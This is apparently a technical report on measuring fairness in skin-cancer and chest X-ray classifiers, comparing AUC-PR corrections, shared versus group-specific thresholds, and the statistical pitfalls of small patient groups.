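Researchers have proposed several corrections. A successful correction would give the two groups in the example the same value, since the classifier performs identically in both.

| Correction | Example, 50% cancers | Example, 10% cancers | ResNet50, lighter skin | ResNet50, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Subtract the prevalence | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
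| Divide by the prevalence | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Rescale: guessing = 0, perfect = 1 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Rescale: worst ranking = 0, perfect = 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Precision-recall-gain | 0.69 | 0.82 | needs the scores | needs the scores |
| Standardise to 10% prevalence | 0.31 | 0.31 | needs the scores | needs the scores |

Subtracting the prevalence from the area under the precision-recall curve makes ResNet50 look twice as good on darker skin as on lighter skin. But a group with many cancers has little room to score above its prevalence. Even a perfect classifier could gain only 0.26 on lighter skin, against 0.67 on darker skin. Dividing the area by the prevalence has the same flaw, though *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports this ratio as an "enrichment ratio".

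Rescaling gives every group the same maximum but doesn't make intermediate scores comparable across groups. Boyd and colleagues prefer to set zero at the worst possible ranking, because setting it at the level of guessing would give a negative score to any classifier that does worse. They say their version reduces the effect of prevalence but don't claim that it eliminates it. For ResNet50, the gap is 0.20 both before and after this rescaling.

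Precision-recall-gain, which Flach and Kull proposed in 2015, changes both axes of the curve. It replaces precision with

precision gain = (precision − p) / ((1 − p) × precision)

where p is the prevalence, and does the same to sensitivity. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that predict where species live, uses it to compare common species with rare ones. Prevalence does cancel out of precision gain, which works out as one minus the false positive rate divided by sensitivity. It doesn't cancel out of the other axis. In the example, a sensitivity of 60% becomes a gain of 0.33 in the first group and 0.93 in the second, and the area ends up larger in the group with fewer cancers. Sutariya and Petersen found another problem, which mostly affects small groups with few cancers. If the very highest score already catches a larger share of the cancers than the prevalence, the start of the curve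 is missing and the area is undefined.

Only standardising both groups to a shared prevalence passes the test. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by reweighting false alarms. To move the first group from 50% to 10% cancers, each false alarm counts nine times, so precision falls from 60 of 70 to 60 of 150. Randomly discarding cases until the prevalence is right gives nearly the same answer, as they showed on credit card fraud data, but it has to be repeated many times to average out random variation.

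The choice of shared prevalence can change which classifier looks best. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that recalculating AUC-PR at 50% prevalence gave model rankings closer to those from AUC-ROC than to those from the original AUC-PR. They advise choosing a value close to the real prevalence, but no single value is close to the prevalence in both Bogotá groups. Recalculating also requires the individual scores, and the Bogotá results table gives only the areas.

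### Choosing a classifier by AUC-PR

Developers also use AUC-PR to choose between versions of a classifier, usually calculating it once for all patients together. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing this way can favour groups in which the disease is more common.

Their first theorem expresses both areas in terms of the false positive rates obtained by using each cancer's score in turn as the threshold. AUC-ROC is one minus the average of those rates. For AUC-PR, each rate is first divided by the share of all lesions flagged at that threshold. AUC-PR is then one minus the product of the average ratio and the share of lesions that are benign. Few lesions are flagged at a high threshold, so the division makes false positives with high scores count for more.

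McDermott and colleagues call it a mistake when a cancer is ranked immediately below a benign lesion. Their second theorem is that swapping the two raises AUC-ROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUC-PR more near the top. Suppose there are ten lesions, with cancers in second and tenth place. Average precision is (1/2 + 2/10) / 2, or 0.35. Moving the cancer in second place up one place raises it to 0.60, while moving the one in tenth place up one place raises it only to 0.36, even though a clinic is more likely to miss the cancer in tenth place. Either swap adds 1/16 to AUC-ROC.

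If one group has a much lower prevalence than the other and its scores are calibrated, most of its scores will be low, and the higher-prevalence group will fill the top of the list. The third theorem is that as the lower prevalence approaches zero, the correction that most improves AUC-PR will almost certainly involve two patients from the higher-prevalence group.

McDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. In one experiment, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the chosen measure. In another, they tried 15 slight shuffles of the ranking at each step and kept the one that scored best on that measure. Selecting by AUC-ROC improved both groups about equally, whereas selecting by AUC-PR favoured the higher-prevalence group in both experiments and lowered the other group's AUC-ROC in the shuffling experiment. However, the simulated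 groups had only 100 or 200 people each, so a prevalence of 1% means just one or two positives.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained models on four datasets covering income, reoffending, law school and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and race in each. Across these eight comparisons, AUC-PR favoured the higher-prevalence group more strongly as the difference in prevalence grew (rank correlation 0.905), but results were mixed where prevalence was similar. None of the datasets contained images, and the prevalence ratios were all well below the simulation's five to one.

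In Bogotá, ResNet50 had the highest overall area under both the precision-recall and ROC curves, so either measure would have favored it. AUC-ROC can still give a small group little weight, because it counts every cancer-benign pair equally and a group with few cancers contributes few pairs.

### When cancers are rare

The main argument for AUC-PR is that AUC-ROC can look excellent while a classifier raises far too many false alarms. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) on 370,704 lesions cropped from whole-body photographs, of which 342 were cancers. The winning program had an AUC-ROC of 0.967, but to find 80% of the cancers, it had to flag about 51 lesions for each one it caught. Checking lesions at random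 would find about one cancer in 1,084. The program's false positive rate at that threshold works out to under 4%, but with about 370,000 benign lesions, even that rate produces thousands of false alarms.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that AUC-ROC is not misleading for rare diseases. They say it measures how well scores separate people with the disease from people without it, and was never meant to show how much harm errors cause. They object that AUC-PR mixes these two things, has no clear interpretation and ignores patients correctly classified as disease-free, who matter in medicine.

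Researchers have responded differently to McDermott and colleagues. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) cites them as a reason to use AUC-ROC. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, still selects models by average precision because it is sensitive to performance among the highest-scored cases, where a screening tool is expected to operate. It also reports AUC-ROC and acknowledges that average precision can't be compared across datasets with different prevalence. This defends AUC-PR for one population but doesn't answer the fairness objection.

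Much of this disagreement is about which part of the list a clinic will use. If a clinic can examine only the few most suspicious lesions, errors near the top matter most and AUC-PR is a reasonable guide. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC-ROC for early cancer screening, where the threshold is low because the aim is to miss as few cancers as possible. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of precancerous changes in the oesophagus, points out that a clinic cannot work out from either area how many false alarms to expect. It can work this out from the number of lesions flagged per cancer at a stated sensitivity.

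### Scoring only the high-sensitivity range

ISIC's first competition, in 2016, ranked entries by average precision over the full range of sensitivity. *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (2016), the organisers' paper, describes this as common practice in computer vision. Møllersen, Zortea and colleagues re-ranked the 25 entries in one part of the competition by their specificity at high sensitivity in *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection* (2017). The winner, with an average precision of 0.64, fell to 11th place at 95% sensitivity and 15th at 98%. The entry that came first at both levels had been 11th on average precision. The test set had only 75 melanomas, so 99% sensitivity meant missing just one, and Møllersen and colleagues warn that rankings at that level can be somewhat arbitrary.

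By 2024 ISIC had switched to a partial AUC-ROC, the area under only the part of the ROC curve where sensitivity is above 80%. A perfect classifier scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. The winner scored 0.1726, so its average specificity over that range was about 86% (0.1726 / 0.2). Like the full AUC-ROC, this measure doesn't change with prevalence, so both groups in the example above would score 0.095. It also doesn't change when a model improves only among cancers that any sensible threshold would already catch.

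The program with the largest area under the precision-recall curve doesn't necessarily raise the fewest false alarms. At 80% sensitivity, the entry with the fewest flagged about 42 lesions per cancer, compared with the winner's 51.

Van Calster and colleagues see no good basis for a fixed sensitivity cut-off such as 80%. Whether a given sensitivity is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms come with it, which depends on specificity and prevalence. A classifier may also need a lower threshold to reach 80% sensitivity in one patient group than in another, so the partial area can combine results from thresholds that no clinic would use together.

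## One decision threshold for groups whose scores differ

A classifier can rank the lesions of two patient groups equally well and still miss far more cancers in one of them. This happens when one group's scores are lower overall and both groups share a threshold. AUC-ROC is the same for both groups because it depends only on the order of the scores within each group.

### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

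Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. In group A, benign lesions are centred on 0 and cancers on 2. The manufacturer sets the threshold at 1.16. That is 0.84 below the centre of the cancers, so 80% of them score above it and sensitivity is 0.80. It is also 1.16 above the centre of the benign lesions, so 12% of them score above it and the false positive rate is 0.12.

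In group B every score is 0.5 lower, perhaps because the photographs came out darker. Scores for benign lesions are centred on −0.5 and scores for cancers on 1.5. The threshold of 1.16 is only 0.34 below the centre for cancers, so sensitivity drops to 0.63. The false positive rate also drops, to 0.05.

The AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. In group A, the difference between the two scores follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is above zero 92% of the time and the AUC-ROC is 0.92. In group B, cancers and benign lesions both score 0.5 lower, which leaves the difference unchanged, so the AUC-ROC is also 0.92.

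| Measure | Group A | Group B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | Neither |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.63 | A |
| Specificity | 0.88 | 0.95 | B |
| Precision, if 10% of lesions are cancers in both groups | 0.42 | 0.59 | B |

An auditor who compared only precision would therefore conclude that the classifier favours group B, even though it misses more than a third of that group's cancers. Calculating a single AUC-ROC for all patients wouldn't reveal the problem either. With equal numbers from each group, it would be 0.915, compared with 0.921 within each group.

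In principle, a separate threshold of 0.66 would give group B exactly the same sensitivity and false positive rate as group A, without retraining the classifier.

That wouldn't work for a group C in which benign lesions are centred on 0, as in group A, but cancers only on 1.5, because the classifier separates them less well. At the shared threshold, group C has the same sensitivity as group B, 0.63, but its false positive rate is still 0.12 and its AUC-ROC is 0.86. Lowering the threshold to 0.66 raises sensitivity to 0.80 but also raises the false positive rate to 0.25. An auditor can't tell from sensitivity alone whether a group resembles B or C, so the audit also needs the false positive rate or the AUC-ROC.

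A shift in scores alone lowers one error rate and raises the other. In Bogotá, ResNet50 had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity on darker skin, so a shift can't be the whole explanation. A shift fits MobileNetV2's results better. It correctly identified a larger share of the cancers on darker skin but a smaller share of the benign lesions, as it would if its scores ran higher there. However, one more missed cancer would have erased the difference in sensitivity.

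### Race gaps in chest X-rays

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether group gaps usually come from the ranking or from the shared threshold. They took 13 public encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and fitted simple classifiers to those numbers, leaving the encoders unchanged. This produced 133 models: 117 for findings on chest X-rays, eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma. The more than 700,000 images came from ten public datasets. They gave each model one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

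They then compared the gap between the best and worst group with the gap expected by chance, which they estimated by repeatedly redrawing the test patients. Two of the chest datasets record race, one from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and one from Stanford Hospital in California.

| Race gaps in 117 chest models | Beth Israel Deaconess | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUC-ROC | 0 | 0 |
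| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median gap in AUC-ROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Typical AUC-ROC gap needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |

The differences between groups also tended to follow the pattern a shift would produce. At Beth Israel Deaconess, the race group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, when about 29 would be expected if the two were unrelated. Among patients under 40 there, the typical model raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. It detected the finding in 50% of X-rays that had it for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. The tendency was much weaker at Stanford, where 48 models showed this pattern and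 39 would be expected.

Still, the contrast between 107 and 0 makes the case look stronger than it is. The false positive rate is calculated from images without the finding, which are usually plentiful. Sensitivity and AUC-ROC depend on images with the finding, which are usually scarcer, so a gap in either has to be larger to be distinguishable from chance. A shift in scores should change sensitivity too, yet no race gap in sensitivity reached significance in either hospital. The median AUC-ROC gap of 0.060 at Beth Israel Deaconess isn't negligible. When the researchers added enough noise to one group's scores to produce a typical AUC-ROC gap of 0.078, their test detected it only 64% of the time. They acknowledge that a gap may exist even when it isn't significant, and call for larger studies designed to show that the groups' AUC-ROCs are equal within a set margin.

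None of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC-ROC within either hospital, but 40 had one when patients from both hospitals were pooled. All 552 Hispanic patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so part of the apparent difference between races was probably a difference between hospitals.

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained 22 encoders of their own to test whether different training would narrow the gap. The median race gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 0.089 with the usual mix of patients and 0.096 with equal numbers of images from each race category. An untrained encoder with random weights gave 0.093. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from what the encoder learns. But the researchers balanced only the encoder's training images. They always trained the simple classifier on top of it on the same unbalanced pool,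 so the experiment doesn't show what effect balancing that pool would have.

The pattern didn't hold for age. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 chest models had a significant age gap in AUC-ROC, so for those models a new threshold would fix only part of the problem.

### Age, sex and skin type in skin-cancer models

The results for the eight skin models differed from those for chest X-rays, and the finding about race in chest X-rays can't simply be applied to skin type. The skin models classified lesions as malignant or benign. The researchers compared age and sex groups in ISIC 2019, a collection of dermoscopic images. They compared skin types in Fitzpatrick17k and Diverse Dermatology Images.

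| Group compared | AUC-ROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin type | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Age | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Sex | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Each entry is the number of models with a significant gap. The median difference in false positive rate between the best and worst age bands was 32 percentage points. One possible reason is that skin cancer is more common in older people, so a classifier that picks up signs of ageing in the surrounding skin may give all older patients' lesions higher scores.

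For skin type, the study found neither a ranking gap nor a threshold gap. The comparison included 689 test images of types V and VI, and an AUC-ROC gap had to reach about 0.074 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. About 96% of the images in this comparison came from Fitzpatrick17k, so the result applies mainly to photographs from dermatology atlases.

The evidence on sex is mixed. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2025) found that a ResNet-50 network ranked smartphone photographs from Brazil significantly better for men (AUC-ROC 0.758) than for women (0.716). A simpler model using ten hand-designed features did slightly better for women (0.745) than for men (0.727). Changing the share of women in the training data from none to all made no significant difference to either model.

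The network's result comes from 50 training runs tested on only two sets of 104 patients each. The 50 runs give a good estimate of how much the training process varies, but they add little information about how the network would do on other patients. The earlier studies that Pedersen and colleagues review also disagree. One study of a 2017 ISIC collection found an AUC-ROC of 0.91 for men and 0.77 for women, while two later studies of larger ISIC collections found no significant difference.

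### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

The best-known evidence of a skin-type gap comes from Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022). In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, they released 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They matched lesions on skin types V and VI with lesions on types I and II that had the same or a similar diagnosis, in patients of the same sex and similar age where possible. The dark-skin group had 48 cancers among 207 lesions, and the light-skin group had 49 among 208. Because prevalence was almost identical, the comparison avoids the problem that distorted precision in Bogotá. The other 241 images, of types III and IV, were not matched.

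The researchers tested three classifiers. They ran ModelDerm, which was available online, in December 2020. DeepDerm was their own reconstruction of a well-known network from 2017. They trained the third on HAM10000, the collection used for the Bogotá networks. All three did far worse than on their original test images, with AUC-ROC over all skin types falling from at least 0.93 to 0.65 for ModelDerm, from 0.88 to 0.56 for DeepDerm and from 0.92 to 0.67 for the HAM10000 network.

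| Classifier | AUC-ROC, light | AUC-ROC, dark | Sensitivity, light | Sensitivity, dark | False positive rate, light | False positive rate, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 | about 0.25 | about 0.11 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.23 | about 0.63 | about 0.33 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.06 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

The AUC-ROCs and the first two classifiers' sensitivities are as published. The other figures are calculated from the gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues list and from the F1 scores (which combine precision and sensitivity) in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study.

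The threshold accounts for much of DeepDerm's 46-point gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin. DeepDerm flagged about 65% of lesions on light skin and 30% on dark skin. But it was a poor classifier for both groups. On light skin it flagged 69% of the cancers and 63% of the benign lesions, which is barely better than choosing at random. On dark skin its AUC-ROC was 0.50, so it ranked lesions no better than chance, and lowering the threshold would have raised the share of benign lesions flagged about as much as the share of cancers flagged.

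The HAM10000 network had the largest gap in AUC-ROC, 0.15 in favour of light skin. Judging by the rates, however, it detected 3 of the 48 cancers on dark skin and 1 of the 49 on light skin, so its sensitivity was slightly higher on dark skin. Both sensitivities were too low to be useful to a patient. The researchers had set each classifier's threshold on its original data, as a manufacturer would. The HAM10000 network's threshold gave a sensitivity of 0.68 on its own dermoscopic test images but nearly zero on Stanford's clinical photographs.

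A new threshold could have recovered some of that sensitivity, but it couldn't have raised any group's AUC-ROC. Daneshjou and colleagues did raise it by training both networks further on images from the new collection. DeepDerm's AUC-ROC was then 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's was 0.74 and 0.77. Three training methods meant to make DeepDerm perform more evenly across groups without new images had left the gap unchanged. The lack of dark-skin images therefore seems to have been at least part of the cause, although the improved networks were tested only on lesions from the same clinics.

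Rare diagnoses also affected the comparison between skin tones. The 2021 version reports that, on common diseases alone, ModelDerm had an AUC-ROC of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. The other two classifiers still did better on light skin.

Lotfinia and colleagues re-tested the gaps reported in nine published studies, including this one, using only the published rates and group sizes. Across six kinds of medical image, 1 of 34 gaps in AUC-ROC was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate. For the three Stanford classifiers, none of the 6 gaps in AUC-ROC was significant, compared with 7 of the 12 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate. Even the HAM10000 network's AUC-ROC gap of 0.15 was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.05 on average. The dermatologists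 who had read the same photographs also had significant gaps in error rates but not in AUC-ROC.

This doesn't rule out that the three classifiers rank lesions worse on dark skin. In the re-test's simulations, where one group's AUC-ROC really was 0.10 lower, the test typically detected the gap in 71% of studies, and a more cautious version detected it in 37%. Correcting for multiple comparisons, which these figures don't include, makes real gaps even harder to detect. All three classifiers ranked lesions better on light skin, and a gap that closed with more training is unlikely to have been entirely due to chance. The re-test shows that the AUC-ROC gaps are much less certain than the sensitivity gaps.

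### A pooled estimate of the skin-type gap

Tjiu and Lu (2025) seem to offer a firmer answer in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies and more than 70,000 test images. They pooled the six studies they list as reporting results by skin tone, and put AUC-ROC at 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, a difference they call significant (p < 0.01). If that is right, the classifiers are worse at ranking lesions on darker skin, and new thresholds alone won't fix the problem.

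The six studies can't support such a precise figure. The review lists one of them, the Stanford study, as a test of a ResNet-50 on 1,850 images with an AUC-ROC of 0.90. The study actually tested three other classifiers on 656 images, with AUC-ROCs from 0.56 to 0.67. It also reported results for three groups of skin types (I–II, III–IV and V–VI), and converting those into the review's two groups would require the individual images.

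Another of the six, a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues, has an AUC-ROC in the skin-tone analysis, but a separate table in the review lists it as reporting only accuracy and excludes it from the main pooling of AUC-ROCs. For two more, Tjiu and Lu mark the skin-tone data as "proxy". Their rules allowed them to infer skin type from descriptions such as "Asian" or from the country where a study took place. They give Taiwan as an example of a population with mostly types III and IV, but they divide lighter from darker groups between those two types.

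That leaves two studies of the six without an obvious problem. Correcting the errors wouldn't necessarily shrink the gap, since the Stanford classifiers' own gaps ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. The direction of the result is plausible, but 0.07 is not a usable estimate of the gap's size. The result also doesn't conflict with the finding of no significant skin-type gap in the eight newer models, because a gap of 0.07 would have fallen just short of the 0.074 that Lotfinia and colleagues typically needed for significance.

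### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed keeping the classifier unchanged and choosing a separate threshold for each group. They describe two possible targets. In cancer detection, "equal opportunity" means equal sensitivity across groups, and "equalized odds" also requires equal false positive rates.

For groups A and B in the example, thresholds of 1.16 and 0.66 equalise both sensitivity and the false positive rate. For groups A and C, the same two thresholds equalise sensitivity at 0.80 but leave false positive rates of 0.12 and 0.25. The only thresholds that equalise both rates for A and C flag everyone or no one, because each threshold corresponds to a point on a group's ROC curve and these two curves meet only at the ends.

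Hardt and colleagues get around this by flagging some patients at random. To give group A the same rates as group C, a clinic could raise group A's threshold to 1.3 and then flag a random 17% of the group A patients below it. Group A's sensitivity would still be 0.80, but its false positive rate would rise from 0.12 to 0.25, roughly doubling its false alarms. The clinic would find no more cancers in either group.

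In general, equalised odds limits performance in every group to what the classifier can achieve for the worst-served one. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because a developer who suffers from poor performance in one group has a reason to collect better data on it. The argument makes more sense for a bank that loses money on bad loans than for a clinic, where the patients picked at random would be the ones harmed, through needless biopsies. Equal sensitivity with two fixed thresholds is a more realistic aim.

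Lowering group B's threshold finds 17 more of every 100 cancers but also flags 7 more of every 100 benign lesions. If 10% of the group's lesions are cancers, that is about four extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. If 2% are cancers, it is about 22 for each. Precision would also still differ between groups with different prevalence.

Whether to use a lower threshold for group B depends partly on why its scores are lower. If its photographs are darker, the low scores are an error and a lower threshold corrects it. But if 10% of lesions are cancers in group A and about 4% in group B, even the best possible classifier would score group B 0.5 lower, because a lesion in that group is less likely to be cancer. At the shared threshold of 1.16, a borderline lesion has a 13% chance of being cancer in either group. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.66 would equalize the error rates, but patients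 with the same risk would be treated differently depending on their group. The clinic would send patients in group B for biopsy at a risk of 5% and send patients in group A home at a risk of 12%.

An auditor can check which case applies by comparing how often lesions with the same score turn out to be cancer in each group (calibration). This check doesn't show why the scores differ. A classifier might give lower scores to dark skin because it has learned that cancer is rarer there, which looks like profiling, or because it responds to sun damage, a cause of cancer that is less common in that group, which looks like sound medicine. Hardt and colleagues proved, with an example not specific to medicine, that two mechanisms of this kind can produce identical scores, outcomes and group labels, so no audit that uses only those three can tell them apart.

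To use a separate threshold for each group, a clinic would have to record every patient's skin type before running the classifier, and a patient on the border between types III and IV could get a different result depending on who recorded it. Each group would also need enough cancers to set its threshold reliably. With the 19 cancers on darker skin in Bogotá, a threshold meant to catch at least 80% would depend on a single lesion, the cancer with the fourth-lowest score. The HAM10000 network's sharp drop in performance at Stanford also suggests that a clinic with different cameras or patients would have to set the thresholds again.

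In *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, Stothers, Xu and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each skin type on a related task, outlining psoriasis in photographs. The best threshold for type VI skin was well below the others, which fits the idea of a downward shift. Using it raised the overlap between one network's outlines and the dermatologists' from 0.475 to 0.590, where 1 is perfect. But the collection had 16 images of type VI skin, and only about 30% of those were used to choose the threshold. For types IV and V, separate thresholds made the outlines worse in 8 of 12 comparisons across three networks and two measures of overlap. Stothers and colleagues suggest that software could assign the skin types, which would save labour but introduce errors. They also point out that thresholds are easier to choose for outlining, because each group has one that gives the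 best overlap. In a yes-or-no classifier, finding more cancers in a group usually means more false alarms in that group.

Setting thresholds by how an image was taken may shrink some gaps without any label for race or skin type. In one of the chest X-ray studies that Lotfinia and colleagues re-tested, Lotter set separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. The race gap in sensitivity fell from 0.077 to 0.042 for one model and from 0.075 to 0.054 for another. A skin clinic might set separate thresholds for different cameras. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they didn't test any threshold changes themselves.

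The legal objection to separate thresholds is that two patients with the same score would get different results because of their race or skin colour. Anti-discrimination law often restricts such decisions, even when they are meant to help the group that does worse. Hardt and colleagues wrote with such law in mind, but they don't examine whether separate thresholds would comply with it. They argue that ignoring race doesn't solve the problem, since other information usually reveals it. In skin-cancer models, the photograph itself shows skin colour. Separate thresholds for age and sex are likely to be less contentious, because both are already in the medical record and doctors are used to separate normal ranges for men and women in blood tests. These are also the two characteristics for which Lotfinia and colleagues found threshold gaps in skin-cancer models.

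A manufacturer that wants to avoid group labels can lower the threshold for everyone. At a shared threshold of 0.66, sensitivity would rise to 0.80 in group B and 0.91 in group A. The false positive rate in group A would double to 0.25, and sensitivity would still differ by 11 points between the groups.

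## How small test groups mislead

ResNet50 found 15 of the 19 cancers on darker skin in Bogotá, a sensitivity of 0.789, compared with 0.886 on lighter skin. If it had found two more, its sensitivity on darker skin would have been 0.895, higher than on lighter skin. Leaving out a few lesions could have a similar effect. The public test set from Jaramillo Arboleda and colleagues has 14 fewer images than the study's results cover. If those 14 included two of the four cancers that ResNet50 missed on darker skin, sensitivity there would be 15 of 17, or 0.882, and the gap would nearly disappear.

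### Each measure has its own sample size

Sensitivity is calculated only from the cancers, specificity only from the benign lesions and precision only from the lesions the classifier flags as cancer. For Bogotá's 58 lesions on darker skin, there are therefore 19 cases for sensitivity and 39 for specificity. The number for precision depends on the classifier, with 31 cases for ResNet50 and 57 for VGG16.

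For a proportion such as sensitivity, one common confidence interval, the Wilson interval, contains every true value s that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. For 15 of 19 cancers, the condition is

|0.789 − s| ≤ 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / 19)

which holds for any s between 0.57 and 0.91. The test is therefore compatible with a network that misses more than four in ten cancers on darker skin and with one that misses fewer than one in ten. The so-called exact interval is a little wider, from 0.54 to 0.94.

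André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of confidence interval in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They took 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, some in dermoscopy, and fitted a distribution to each model's outputs so that its true accuracy was known. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets and counted how often each interval contained the true value, which a 95% interval should do 95% of the time. With ten cases, the Wilson interval came close to 95%. Two common versions of the bootstrap, which recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the test set, reached only 88% to 91%. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so it contained the true value too often. Above about 25 cases, the choice between Wilson and the bootstrap made little practical difference. The worst failures came mostly from test sets in which some diagnoses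 were much rarer than others, as cancers usually are.

The bootstrap fails when a classifier gets every case right or every case wrong, because every resample gives the same result. VGG16 classified none of the 39 benign lesions on darker skin as benign, so the bootstrap interval for its specificity would run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 9%.

### The Bogotá tests with the right denominators

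Morales-Forero and colleagues tested each gap between lighter and darker skin with a z value, which is the gap divided by its standard error. By convention, a z value beyond 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The standard error is

√(r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where r is the rate in both groups combined and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. For sensitivity these should be the 79 and 19 cancers. The published z values come out only if n₁ and n₂ are 107 and 58, the total numbers of lesions in each group. In effect, the published test treated benign lesions as evidence about how well the network finds cancer.

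| ResNet50 | Lighter skin (95% interval) | Darker skin (95% interval) | Published z | Recalculated z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70 of 79 (80% to 94%) | 15 of 19 (57% to 91%) | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Specificity | 20 of 28 (53% to 85%) | 23 of 39 (43% to 73%) | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Precision | 70 of 78 (81% to 95%) | 15 of 31 (32% to 65%) | 5.87 | 4.70 |

The intervals and recalculated values are this report's own, as are the other recalculations from Bogotá below. Morales-Forero and colleagues did not publish them.

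ResNet50's gaps in sensitivity and specificity weren't significant in the original paper either, but they appeared closer to significance than they were. The p-value for sensitivity, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the network were equally sensitive in both groups, rises from 0.095 to about 0.27 when recalculated. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range for the true gap of 6 points in favour of darker skin to 33 points in favour of lighter skin.

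The correction removes the significant specificity gaps that the paper reports for two other networks, MobileNetV2 (z = 2.38) and VGG16 (z = 2.58). With the right denominators, MobileNetV2's z value falls to 1.59 and VGG16's falls to 2.09. The z test is unreliable for VGG16, however, because the network correctly classified only three benign lesions, all on lighter skin. If skin type made no difference, all three would come from the lighter-skinned group about 7% of the time, which is too often to count as significant. After the correction, none of the five networks has a significant specificity gap.

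The published test of AUC-ROC has the same flaw because it treats the area under the curve as a percentage of patients. ResNet50's AUC-ROC was 0.877 on lighter skin and 0.776 on darker skin. The z value for this gap falls from 1.70 to 1.31 when calculated with a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil, which accounts for the numbers of cancers and benign lesions. The interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 0.25.

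The gap in precision is far too large to be chance, but the part due to the network's own performance could be. The higher prevalence on lighter skin made the odds of cancer after a positive call 5.8 times higher there, with an interval of 2.9 to 11.6. The network's performance accounts for a further factor of 1.6, but its interval of 0.8 to 3.4 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

### Why equal groups show a gap

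Suppose ResNet50 had a true sensitivity of 0.867 on both lighter and darker skin. A test with 79 cancers in one group and 19 in the other would still almost always show a gap in sensitivity. Either group could score higher by chance, and the average gap, ignoring direction, would be about 7 points. The observed gap was just under 10 points.

When researchers report the difference between the best and worst groups, chance produces a larger gap if they compare more groups. Chance has usually raised the best group's score and lowered the worst group's. The next table shows this effect for a classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.85 in every group, tested on 300 cancers divided equally among the groups.

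| Groups | Cancers in each group | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 3 points |
| 3 | 100 | 6 points |
| 6 | 50 | 13 points |

Part of the increase comes from the groups getting smaller, but six groups would still show an average gap of about 7 points if each had 150 cancers. A researcher who reports all six Fitzpatrick types will therefore tend to find a bigger gap than one who reports two broad groups, even with the same classifier and patients.

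Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst. When they simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences. They also point out that a few groups of very uneven size can exaggerate the differences as much as many equal groups.

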